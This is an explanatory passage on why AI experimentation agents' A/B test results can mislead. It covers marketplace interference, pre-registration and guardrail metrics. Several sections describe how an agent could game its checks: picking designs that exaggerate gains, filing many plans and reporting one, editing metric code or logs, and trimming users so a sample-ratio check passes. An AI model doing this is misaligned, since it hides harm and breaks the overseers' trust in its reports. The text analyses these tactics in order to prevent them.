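On advertising platforms, the comparison can fail even if no user affects another. The platform randomly decides which users may see each advert, but its targeting algorithm then shows the advert to the people in that group who seem most likely to respond. Different adverts therefore reach different audiences, a problem researchers call divergent delivery.

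In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) tested 14 adverts on Facebook, most of them recruiting for the City of Detroit, and found that different adverts reached different mixes of people. The adverts reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for adverts about a domestic violence unit and 47.4% for adverts about patrol officers. The researchers could see gender, but not the more detailed information that Facebook's algorithm uses to choose who sees each advert.

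Such differences can reverse a result. Suppose advert A persuades 10% of keen gardeners and 2% of other people, while advert B persuades 9% and 1%. A does better with both groups. If the platform shows A to an audience with 30% gardeners and B to one with 70%, A's overall rate is 4.4% and B's is 6.6%.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, checked 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. In 22% of comparisons of a user trait, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The figure was 0.16% in 3,204 lift tests, which compare people eligible for a campaign with similar people from whom Meta withholds it. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, argue that this divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser wants to know how each advert will perform with the targeting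 it will actually get.

That is a good defence if the advertiser only has to choose an advert for the same platform, but it does not help an agent that stores the explanation. An agent that records B's message as more persuasive and uses it on posters will have chosen the worse message. Identical campaign settings can remove most of the imbalance, but Burtch and colleagues found only three tests in their main sample that met all their conditions.

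### How choosing the largest difference selects for interference

An experimentation agent that looks for the largest measured difference will also find changes that take from the control group. Suppose a change creates g new purchases in the treatment group and moves m purchases there from a control group of the same size. The treatment group gains g + m and the control group loses m, so

measured difference = g + 2m

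Each moved purchase counts twice in the difference between the groups, although it is worth nothing to the company. In the ride example, g is 0 and m is 40, which gives the difference of 80 rides. An agent would prefer a change that moves 10 purchases (a difference of 20) to one that creates 15 (a difference of 15). If launched to everyone, the rejected change would have added 30 purchases, while the chosen one would add none.

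The problem can be severe when the agent tries many changes. Suppose g and m vary independently across changes and follow bell curves of equal width. Because the formula doubles m, moved purchases account for four fifths of the variance in the measured difference. On average, only a fifth of the winner's lead over a typical change is real. Larger samples would not help, because this holds even if the agent measures every difference perfectly.

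An agent can make this mistake without intending to mislead, and it may never learn where the purchases came from. People make the same mistake when they pick the treatment with the largest difference from control, but an agent can search through many more options, and shifting demand is often easier than creating it. Discounts, countdown clocks and better placement can all shift purchases from control sellers to treated ones.

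A broad metric gives only partial protection. Jiang and colleagues report platform-wide sales for Kuaishou's A/B Agent. This metric would show whether treated users bought more through short videos and less elsewhere in the app, but not whether they bought scarce goods that control users would otherwise have bought.

### Hundreds of tests at once

Agents can also run so many tests at once that the changes affect each other's results. Suppose a shop has a hundred reassuring badges. Seeing any one of them raises purchases by 2%, and seeing more adds nothing because the user is already reassured. If the agent shows each badge to a random 1% of users, about 37% of a badge's audience sees no other badge. The badge makes a difference only for those users, so each test shows a gain of about 0.74%. Adding up the hundred results gives a forecast of 74%, but launching all the badges would raise purchases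 by only 2%.

Giving each test its own users, as AgentX does with separate traffic groups, prevents such clashes within a test but doesn't prevent effects that pass through the market. It also makes this forecast worse, because each badge's test would measure the full 2%. The company can avoid the error by launching one badge and then testing the others on top of it, or by testing the whole package against the original page.

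Testing in sequence works only if the market has room to grow. If the ride-hailing company launched five perks one after another, and each beat the previous version by 22%, the agent would report that rides had risen by 173%, even though drivers would still be supplying 800 rides.

### Rival agents in one market

Companies can also disturb each other's experiments. If a rival cuts its prices during a randomised test, both groups see the same cut, so the comparison remains fair. But the result may not last once the rival responds to the winning change.

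Agents that learn from price changes over time face a harder problem. Suppose two firms with no costs each sell 100 − 2 × (own price) + 1 × (rival's price) units. A firm that raises its price by 1 on its own loses two sales, but if both firms happen to raise their prices by 1 together, each loses only one. A firm that ignores its rival and has only seen the two prices move together will therefore underestimate how many sales it would lose by raising its price alone. It will calculate that the best price is 50, which is what a monopolist would charge, while the competitive price is about 33.

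Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, prove that this can happen without the firms communicating. In their model, each firm first tries random prices, then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales. The firms choose their early prices independently, but their later prices begin to move together. Prices end above the competitive level if the firms start from similar average prices on the same side of that level. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston gave similar results.

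By contrast, most of the algorithms simulated in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reached competitive prices within a few rounds. Baek and colleagues also cite research in which prices returned to the competitive level when firms kept making independent random changes. An agent that keeps randomising its prices may therefore be safer than one that experiments briefly and then relies on the demand curve it estimated.

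### When an ordinary test is good enough

Many changes cause too little interference to matter. Karrer and colleagues expect that many product changes at Facebook may not need a special design. Liu and colleagues had not yet seen interference reverse the sign of an effect.

Johari, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Interference Matter?*, argue that a company may be better off with the ordinary test, despite its bias. They model a marketplace with limited stock and consider changes that push customers in one direction whatever the stock level, such as a clearer cancellation policy. If such a change has no total effect, it has no effect on anyone, so both groups behave identically and the ordinary test keeps its false positive rate of 5%. If the change has an effect, the ordinary test exaggerates it and is more likely to detect it than an unbiased method.

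Johari and colleagues' model always leaves some chance of a free listing, so this result doesn't cover the ride example, in which the discount affects riders but not total rides. If a few cars stood idle on quiet evenings, the discount would add a few rides, and the test would be right to detect a gain. But it would still overstate the gain, so the company might pay for a discount that brings in almost nothing.

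The argument also applies only to deciding whether a single change has a positive effect, so it does not cover an agent that ranks many changes by size. It also fails for changes that help when stock is plentiful and hurt when it is scarce, such as a pricing rule that responds to the number of free drivers. Johari and colleagues find that the ordinary test can be arbitrarily worse for such changes, which an agent that tunes prices or rankings can easily produce. *Price Experimentation* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that a price test can even point in the wrong direction if the goal is profit.

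### Three ways to reduce interference and one to measure it

Cluster assignment keeps users or sellers who affect each other in the same group. Airbnb did it in five steps:

1. It recorded which listings guests viewed in the same search session.
2. A model used these records to place listings that guests often viewed together close to each other.
3. An algorithm repeatedly split the listings in two, which gave clusters of up to 1,000.
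4. Chance decided whether a whole cluster got the higher or the lower fee.
5. The analysts compared bookings, and based the margin of error on clusters instead of single listings.

Some connections always cross between clusters, and reducing this leakage can mean losing much of the sample. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes LinkedIn's attempt to study creators by keeping each creator's viewers in one group. About 30% of the connections still crossed between groups. Dropping the creators with the worst leakage removed 85% of the sample but lowered that figure by only 1.3 percentage points, because their viewers stayed connected to everyone else. A newer method, which drops a few creators at a time and reassigns their viewers after each round, cut the leakage to under 10% and doubled the test's power.

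A time-period design, or switchback, changes the whole market at once. The ride-hailing company would toss a coin each evening to decide whether everyone or no one gets the discount, then compare the two kinds of evening. This works badly if one period affects the next. Airbnb guests, for example, may look at listings for weeks before they book. Longer periods reduce that problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

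A split-budget design creates two separate markets. At LinkedIn it works like this:

1. Chance divides the members into two equal groups.
2. The system divides every advertiser's budget in half and reserves one half for each group.
3. One group gets the new version.
4. The analysts compare the two markets.

The advertiser with $100 now has $50 to spend on each group, so the treatment group can't take money from the control group. The design works only if the company can divide the budget or stock and each half behaves like the full market. Smaller pieces are less likely to behave that way, which is a problem for an agent with hundreds of tests. Liu and colleagues left the problem of running several such tests at once to future work.

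| What the ride-hailing company assigns | Rides with discount | Rides without | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual riders | 440 | 360 | +22% |
| Whole cities, in two matched halves | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Whole evenings | 800 | 800 | 0% |
| Riders, with half the cars reserved for each group | 400 | 400 | 0% |

The company can also test one design against another, as Airbnb and Facebook did. It randomly divides the clusters into two sets, assigns treatment by individual in one set and by whole cluster in the other, and compares the estimated effects. A clear gap reveals interference and gives a minimum for its size. But a small gap is hard to detect. An earlier Airbnb test with a milder price change could not measure the bias even with millions of listings.

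### Why an agent may prefer the biased design

Most of these designs make it harder to detect a real effect. In Facebook's jobs test, the margin of error was 5.1 percentage points with individual assignment and 17.8 with assignment by commuting area. Matching the smaller margin would have required about 12 times as many commuting areas, and there are fewer than 20,000 of them in the world.

If the effect had been a tenth as large, with the same margins of error, the ordinary test would have shown a significant gain of 7.2%, give or take 5.1. The cluster test would have shown 5.0%, give or take 17.8, which is not significant and would count as a failure. An agent rewarded for significant gains would therefore do better with the ordinary test, because it is more precise and because it overstates the gain.

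The agent could truthfully defend choosing the ordinary test by saying that it has more statistical power. A reviewer could not tell from this defense whether the agent wanted precision or a favorable result. The company, rather than the agent, should therefore decide which kinds of change need a design that accounts for interference. The obvious candidates are changes to prices, rankings, scarce stock and advertising auctions.

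An unbiased design can have more statistical power than a biased one. In LinkedIn's two advertising marketplaces, Liu and colleagues looked at effects that an unbiased split-budget test would detect 80% of the time. A time-period test, which is biased, would detect them about 5% of the time, no more often than it would report an effect that did not exist. Assigning whole campaigns to treatment or control, which is also biased, would detect them 5% of the time in one marketplace and 12% in the other.

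Because an agent runs so many tests, they can also help the company measure the bias. The company could pick a random sample of the agent's winners and run each under both an ordinary and a cluster design. A single comparison might be too noisy, but averaging a hundred independent ones would cut the error to about a tenth of that of a single comparison. The company would then know roughly what share of the agent's reported gains came from the treatment changing the control group.

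## Pre-registration for an agent's experiments

A company can pre-register an agent's experiment by fixing the hypothesis, design, metrics, analysis, duration and decision rule in a dated record before anyone, including the agent, can see results. The agent may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which comparison it planned. If the company bases its decision on that comparison alone, the false positive rate stays at the stated 5%.

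### What registration changed for human researchers

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success almost as often as before.

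This is a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop. New heart drugs may also have become less effective. The registry opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before then, so many were probably under way when they registered.

Some psychology journals publish registered reports, where they review the study plan and decide whether to publish before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of this gap probably arises because ordinary journals prefer positive results, though researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of.

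Registration without a detailed plan seems to achieve little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, but found signs of a reduction when researchers had also filed an analysis plan. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that registered cancer trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

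Researchers also depart from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, estimates that 29% to 37% of studies changed a primary outcome and 50% to 75% changed a secondary one. Many of the articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change, which would make it less worrying. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found changes to the primary outcome in 130 of 389 medical trials, and those trials reported effects 16% larger on average than the others. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found that the most common change in gastroenterology journals was to the time of measurement. An agent makes a similar change when it picks the week of an A/B test with the best results.

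Asking people to check reports against plans may not be enough. The 2023 review mentions a trial in which giving peer reviewers at medical journals information about each study's registration had no detectable effect on discrepancies.

### A complete record for the checkout test

The pre-registration has to describe the agent as well as the experiment, because a different model version, or the same model with another prompt, might propose a different test. The prompt may also contain earlier results that influenced the plan. The number of attempts needs a limit because an agent can write a new plan in seconds.

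For the shop's shorter checkout page, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Registered on 8 January 2027. First visitor assigned on 11 January. |
| Hypothesis | The shorter page raises the share of visitors who buy, because fewer give up while filling in forms. |
| Unit of assignment | Browser cookie, half to each page, with a new random seed. |
| Primary metric | Share of visitors who pay for an order within 7 days of their first visit, from the query below. |
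| Exclusions | Bots identified before assignment. Nobody may drop other visitors, days or orders. The platform restores lost orders from the payment provider's records. |
| Duration | 28 days of new visitors, about 200,000 per group, then 7 days for the last of them to buy. No extension. |
| Power | 80% for a lift of 2.7%, and 18% for a lift of 1%. |
| Early stopping | For harm only, by the platform, using an anytime-valid test on payment errors. The new page then does not launch. |
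| Analysis | Difference between the two shares with an ordinary 95% interval, calculated once, on 15 February. |
| Guardrails | Payment errors, now affecting 1% of visitors: the 95% interval must lie below a rise of 0.1 percentage points. Support requests, now from 2% of visitors: below a rise of 0.15 points. |
| Validity check | No result if the group sizes differ from an equal split by more than chance allows (p < 0.001). |
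| Decision rule | Launch if the interval for the primary metric lies above zero and both guardrails hold. Otherwise keep the current page. |
| Agent | Checkout agent 3.2, with the exact version and settings of its language model. |
| Prompt | Full text on file, including the results of four earlier checkout tests. |
| Tools | The agent can submit plans and read the final report. It cannot read outcomes before 15 February or edit this record, the query or the logs. |
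| Earlier drafts | Six, all on file. No test of this page has run before. |
| Attempts allowed | One. The platform may restart the test if assignment fails before anyone sees an outcome. |
| Other analyses | Any, if labelled exploratory. |

The primary metric is code, so nobody has to interpret it later:

```sql
SELECT a.version,
       AVG(CASE WHEN EXISTS (
             SELECT 1 FROM payments p
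             WHERE p.visitor_id = a.visitor_id
               AND p.paid_at >= a.first_visit
               AND p.paid_at <  a.first_visit + INTERVAL '7 days'
           ) THEN 1.0 ELSE 0.0 END) AS share_who_bought
FROM assignments a
WHERE a.test_id = 'short-checkout-1'
  AND a.bot_before_assignment = FALSE
GROUP BY a.version;
```

This query fixes several choices that an agent could otherwise make after seeing the results. It counts a visitor only once even if they buy twice, includes visitors who never reach the checkout, and gives those who arrive on the last day the same seven days to buy as everyone else. The payment records come from the payment provider, so an error in the new page can't inflate the metric by reporting a sale twice, which matters if the agent wrote the page's code.

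The power entry guards against a different mistake, concluding that the page is useless because the test found no significant gain. A page with a true lift of 1% would show no significant gain in this test 82% of the time.

### Can code hold an agent to its plan?

Medical researchers who register a plan carry it out themselves, and the evidence suggests that about a third of them change the primary outcome. An experiment platform can carry out the plan itself. It can block the assignment of visitors until the record is complete, withhold the outcomes until the end date, run the stored query and print the result beside the plan. The agent could still write a misleading summary, but it could not replace the planned metric in the platform's report.

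This would bind a human experimenter just as well, so it is an advantage of the platform more than of the agent. But if the platform logs everything an agent reads, the company can also check whether the agent saw any outcomes before it wrote the plan. No one can check this as thoroughly for a person, who may have glanced at a dashboard or talked to a colleague.

The protection depends on real limits to the agent's access. Sargsyan's experiment with the hidden test file showed that an instruction in a prompt may not be enough. An agent that can edit the metric's code, the assignment table or the logs can alter the result without changing the plan.

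Even with perfect enforcement, registration can fail in at least four ways.

The agent may register many plans and report only one. If it files ten plans for the same useless page, each with a different, unrelated metric, it has a 22% chance of a significant gain, the same as an agent that picks the best of ten metrics afterwards. The winning plan's record will still look flawless. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* mentions two defences that public registries use: AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and OSF makes every plan public after a set period. An agent could easily get around the first by rewording its plans, so a company's platform should group plans by the page they test and list all of them in every report. If the platform allows three attempts, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 1.67% in each. Someone other than the agent must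 decide whether a slightly altered page counts as a new idea.

A plan may also be registered too late. In the sample from which Chen and colleagues drew their trials, 16.5% of trials were registered after the study was complete. Suppose an agent is testing a new page that has no effect. Halfway through, it sees a significant gain and only then registers a plan for the full test. The final analysis will show a significant gain about 34% of the time if it includes visitors from the first half, but 2.5% of the time if it includes only visitors who arrive after registration. The agent may therefore use old results to choose a hypothesis, as long as it tests the hypothesis on new data.

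A vague plan lets the agent fill in the details later. Another 13.2% of the trials that Chen and colleagues checked had registered no clear primary outcome. Requiring the plan to be written as code removes much of this vagueness, but the code could still prompt a language model to "remove unusual days", and the model would then choose which days to remove with the outcomes in view. If a plan needs such a judgement, the platform should hide the outcomes from the person or model making it.

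Finally, an agent can faithfully follow a bad plan. The ride-hailing company could register its discount test in full, run it as planned and still report a 22% gain that would vanish after launch. A two-day test of the "picked for you" panel would mislead the company in the same way. An agent exploiting the scoring could also choose a design that it expects to exaggerate the gain, and register it openly. The record might even make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The record still helps in such cases because a reviewer can reject the design before any user sees the change, when there is no attractive result to defend. Registered reports work on the same principle.

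### Three proposals from 2026

Three papers from 2026 apply pre-registration to AI, but they give the AI very different roles.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is about experiments in which agents are the participants, such as studies of how language models respond to economic games or moral dilemmas. To show how much the set-up matters, Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. The study combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some versions, the models showed stronger anchoring than people usually do. In others they showed none, or their estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could therefore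 choose a version to support almost any conclusion.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template must state the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the limit on retries and the rules for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which is why the checkout record lists earlier drafts. They may change the study partway through if the plan includes a rule for doing so. For example, the shop could plan to keep the test open for up to six weeks if fewer visitors arrive than expected, since total traffic does not show which page is ahead.

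Vaccaro also argues that cheap experiments need registration more, because the low price makes a hidden search easier. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who argue that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro is right about the risk, but cheap experiments are also hard to police, because a researcher can run one privately, register it afterwards and state that data collection has not begun. A live A/B test needs thousands of real visitors and usually takes weeks, and the platform records when the first visitor arrived. Registration should therefore be easier to enforce in A/B tests than in the experiments for which Vaccaro designed the template.

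*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* describes a protocol for studies that use an AI as a measuring instrument to label data. In such studies, a researcher can try different prompts until the labels support the desired conclusion. To prevent this, the researcher fixes the prompt and analysis, registers them with a list of eligible model families, and runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher cannot tune the prompt to that model because it does not exist yet at registration. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

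The study tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which was presumably none because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which was about half the time. The researchers applied 11 combinations of prompts and settings to 20 models. They counted a false finding if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When a combination produced a false finding with one model, it failed to do so with the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the study's own pre-registered run, this happened in 6 of 7 cases.

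The diary results show how much committing in advance reduces false findings. Only 44 of the 184 usable runs (24%) gave a false finding, but a researcher free to search the combinations would have found at least one in 15 of the 18 models with usable answers. A researcher committed to a combination that had worked on the previous model would have found one 27% of the time, hardly more often than with a random combination. That is still far above 5%, but the 53% threshold was lenient, since random guessing on 100 diaries would reach it 31% of the time.

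In an A/B test, using data from future visitors gives the same protection as testing on a model that does not yet exist. The protocol itself would be useful when a language model produces the metric, for example by scoring support chats for customer satisfaction. An agent could adjust the scoring prompt until past chats from the treatment group scored higher. Fixing the prompt and having a later model score new chats from both groups would probably remove most of that advantage.

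The AI is the researcher in Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), *EviGraph*. This system proposes hypotheses, runs machine learning experiments and writes papers, and it works in stages:

1. It sorts its hypotheses into groups and plans a small pilot experiment for each group. The plan contains a prediction for every hypothesis and a result that would count against it.
2. It runs the pilots, compares the results with the predictions and selects the best-supported group.
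3. It writes what the prompts call a registered protocol for a full experiment, with the data, comparisons, metrics and conditions for a valid run.
4. A separate program runs the experiment and stores the results in records that the agents are not supposed to change.
5. The system checks whether hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim fit together, and rewrites the parts that do not.

The prompts also include an instruction to keep a valid negative result. But the plans are internal, and the system can revise them. If no pilot adequately supports a hypothesis, the system may try new pilots or new hypotheses while its budget lasts. In Ren and colleagues' example, the system found, after an experiment had run successfully, that its hypothesis did not address the stated research gap. It then rewrote the hypothesis, the experiment, the finding and the claim. This may make the paper more coherent,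 but the system did not fix the final hypothesis before seeing any results.

EviGraph could trace 38% of the claims in its papers to evidence from its own research, compared with 27% for the best rival system. Ren and colleagues compared whole systems, so it is unclear how much the registered plans contributed to the difference. For live tests, the most useful parts are the protected records and the stated result that would count against each hypothesis. An experimentation agent that rewrites its hypothesis should have to file a new plan and wait for data from new visitors.

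| Experiment | Role of the AI | What should not exist when the plan is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro | Participant | The AI's responses |
| *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* | Measuring instrument | The model that will label the data |
| Ren and colleagues | Researcher | The results of the planned experiment |
| Live A/B test | Experimenter | The behaviour of the assigned users |

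### Room for exploration

A common objection is that fixed plans stifle discovery, since many good ideas start with an unexpected result.

Pre-registration leaves room for such ideas if the company separates exploratory from confirmatory analysis. In exploratory analysis, the agent looks for ideas and may use any metric or user group. In confirmatory analysis, it tests one idea that it fixed beforehand, on data that played no part in suggesting it. If a page is useless, searching 20 unrelated user groups or metrics still gives a 40% chance of finding an apparent gain. If the agent then registers a new test of the most promising result, that test has only a 2.5% chance of showing a false gain, so the two steps together mislead the company about 1% of the time.

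Some evidence suggests that registration does not make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two kinds equally novel and creative, and the registered reports more rigorous. The ratings don't cover ideas that researchers never pursued because registration seemed too much trouble.

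An agent can write the plan with almost no effort. Pre-registration mainly requires time and traffic for a second test, and a reviewer's attention. No one could carefully review plans for the roughly 100 experiments that YouTube's agents run each week. But most of those experiments could remain exploratory, and only candidates about to launch would need a registered test. The nine improvements that Wang and colleagues report would have needed nine such tests.

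## Guardrail metrics and how an agent can satisfy them without being safe

A pre-registered plan settles which gain will count, but a page that raises purchases can also break payments or drive customers away, so companies add guardrail metrics to their experiments. Some guardrails detect harm, such as more complaints, slower pages or fewer returning customers. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev et al., 2017) gives the example of page load time on Microsoft's MSN and Bing. Microsoft does not want a new feature to slow the page down, though a quick page does not prove that the feature works. Other guardrails detect an invalid test, in which the two groups no longer form a fair comparison. The record for the checkout test has both kinds, with limits on payment errors and support requests and a check on the sizes of the groups.

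An agent can pass both kinds and still do damage, because each guardrail detects only certain problems, and only above a certain size.

### When the groups are the wrong size

Suppose a test planned as an even split records 821,588 users in control and 815,482 in treatment, or 50.2% against 49.8%. The difference looks harmless. A speaker presents a real test with almost these numbers in a talk published by VWO, which sells testing software.

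We can test whether chance explains the gap by treating each assignment as the toss of a fair coin. With 1,637,070 users, each group should have 818,535, and the standard deviation of a group's size is √(1,637,070 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 640 users. The control group has 3,053 more than expected, which is 4.77 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 2 of every million tests, so this is a sample ratio mismatch, and the assignment or the logging is almost certainly broken.

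Such faults are common. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's tests have one. Microsoft hides the results of any test whose group sizes give a p-value below 0.0005, which would happen by chance in only 1 in 2,000 sound tests. Without a check, a fault can go unnoticed for years. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report that a fault probably affected the assignment in up to 7,004 of the 32,487 headline tests in their archive from the media company Upworthy. They suspect that caching kept the website from choosing headlines at random.

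### How a worse page can look better

Users missing from the logs are seldom typical. Lukas Vermeer's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a real test in which the new version took about five seconds longer to load. This interfered with the tracking, and the logs contained 9,463 control users but only 7,681 treatment users. In the logs, 235 control users and 193 treatment users converted, so the new version appeared to raise the conversion rate by 1.18%, from 2.48% to 2.51%. That gain was far from significant, but an agent that ranks versions by measured lift would still have ranked the slower version first. If the 1,782 missing users gave up before the page loaded, the new version's true conversion rate was 2.04%, which is 18% below control.

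Unhappy users can disappear from the data in the same way. If a confusing page drives people away before the software counts them, the users who remain will look more satisfied than the control group.

The error can also make an improvement look like a decline. When MSN increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, engagement seemed to fall because a bot filter had removed some real users who clicked a lot. After correcting this, Microsoft found that the change had raised engagement.

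The check on group sizes misses smaller losses. In the checkout test, with 200,000 visitors per group and a threshold of p < 0.001, the groups must differ by about 2,080 visitors to fail. A page that loses 1% of its visitors before they are counted would therefore pass slightly more than half the time. If those visitors would never have bought anything, the page would show a false lift of 1%, as large as many real improvements. The checkout record avoids this because its query counts everyone the platform assigned, including those who leave before the page appears. A company that instead counts visitors when the page reports that it has loaded relies on code the agent may have written.

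An agent can also make a failed check pass without repairing the comparison. It could delete control users at random until the group sizes match, but the impatient users would still be missing from treatment. It could also drop the users affected by the fault. Microsoft advises analysts to look for a group in which the fault arises, such as people using a particular browser, because the data on everyone else may be sound. This is good advice for finding a bug, but an agent that knows the outcomes could search for a set of users that both passes the check and shows a gain.

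Group sizes are also harder to check when an agent moves traffic towards the versions that are doing well. As Vermeer notes, the expected sizes then depend on the results so far, so simple totals are not enough to check them. The platform would have to record every change in the traffic shares and account for it. Whether or not the agent shifts traffic, the platform should run the check before it shows the agent any outcomes.

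### Why "no significant harm" does not show safety

One guardrail rule is to launch a winning page unless the test shows statistically significant harm. Suppose a new checkout page raises the share of visitors with payment errors from 1% to 1.2%. With 5,000 visitors per group, the test has only a 16% chance of showing a significant rise, so the page passes 84% of the time. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule by running small tests or choosing noisy guardrail metrics, even when the page does harm.

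A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company sets a margin ε, the largest loss it would accept, and launches only if the data show that the loss is smaller. For a metric where higher is better, with true effect δ, the test compares

δ ≤ −ε (the harm is at least as large as the margin)

with

δ > −ε (any harm is smaller than the margin)

The page passes if the lower end of its confidence interval lies above −ε. For errors and complaints, where lower is better, the upper end must lie below ε. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the harmful page would pass the small test less than 1% of the time. A harmless page would pass only about 7% of the time. The agent would therefore have a reason to collect more data.

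The table applies this to the two guardrails in the checkout record. All figures are in percentage points.

| Guardrail | Visitors per group | Measured rise | 95% interval | Margin | Significant harm? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment errors | 200,000 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Support requests | 200,000 | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.17 | 0.15 | No | No |
| Payment errors, larger test | 2,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

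The rise in support requests is not statistically significant, but the true rise could be larger than the shop is willing to accept. Similarly, the guardrail intervals of Kuaishou's A/B Agent all include zero, but they rule out only harms beyond their lower ends. In the last row, by contrast, the page does harm, but less than the margin allows. A company may want to know about such harm even if it tolerates it.

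An agent that sets its own margin for how much a guardrail metric may worsen could make almost any page it tests pass, so people should set the margin for each metric and keep it the same across tests.

### When every guardrail must pass

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify combines its tests into one decision. It recommends launching a change only if:

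1. at least one success metric improves significantly;
2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
3. no metric gets significantly worse;
4. no check on the quality of the test fails, including the one for sample ratio mismatch.

For example, a test meant to increase music listening might use podcast listening as a guardrail, to check that any increase doesn't come from people listening to fewer podcasts.

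Success metrics need a Bonferroni correction because a change can launch by passing the test on any one of them, so adding metrics raises the chance of a false positive. Guardrails don't need this correction because a change must pass all of them. At the 5% level that Schultzberg and colleagues use, a change that has worsened one guardrail metric by the full margin will pass every guardrail at most 5% of the time, however many there are.

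The cost falls on good changes. If a harmless change faces ten independent guardrails, and each test has 80% power to show that it is harmless, it will pass them all only 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of the time. To prevent this, Schultzberg and colleagues design each test for a power of

1 − β / (G + 1)

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a good change and G is the number of guardrails. With β at 20% and ten guardrails, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly twice as many users. The last two conditions can also block good changes, but Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* calls their effect on power negligible when their combined rate of false alarms is around 1%.

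The checkout record lists 80% power to detect a 2.7% lift, but that figure doesn't account for the guardrails. A page with that lift and no side effects would also have to pass both of them, so it would launch only about 66% of the time if the three metrics are independent.

Strict guardrails therefore create pressure to loosen them, and some of that pressure is reasonable. Airbnb's system, as described by InfoQ (2021), is meant to stop a team from improving its own metrics while harming another team's. Of its three guardrails, one limits how far a metric may fall before the result needs escalation, another concerns the experiment's statistical power, and the third flags significant negative effects. The power guardrail matters most for agents, because it stops them from passing the other checks by running a test too small to detect harm.

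Airbnb also has a faster check for sudden, serious faults. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, explains that this check covers only the first 24 hours of an experiment, after which slower but fuller results take over. An agent that decided after one day would have passed only this check.

### AgentX from idea to launch

Kuaishou's engineers faced the same tension between safety and speed when they built AgentX, a closed loop that improves the company's recommendations. *AgentX*, published in June 2026, describes four stages:

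1. The Brainstorm Agent turns a general goal into a few ranked proposals, using past experiments, documentation of Kuaishou's systems, data analysis and research papers. The proposals then go through automated checks and human review.
2. The Developing Agent writes the code and tests it. Every new feature has to be off by default, so that merging the code changes nothing for users.
3. The Evaluation Agent puts the change into a live test, reads the results and gives a verdict of KEEP, EXTEND or DISCARD. It also records why failed ideas failed.
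4. Harness Evolution looks for recurring mistakes in the agents' work and rewrites one agent's instructions at a time. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they score better on the same tasks and pass a safety check.

Over three weeks, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went into live tests and 10 qualified for launch. Most rejections (65%) happened because another experiment was already using the same setting, so those ideas were not necessarily bad. Each copy ran about 12 tests at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. Engineers' ideas were about twice as likely to reach launch (5.1% compared with 2.7%), but AgentX tried so many more that it produced 3.7 times as much gain in app time per worker.

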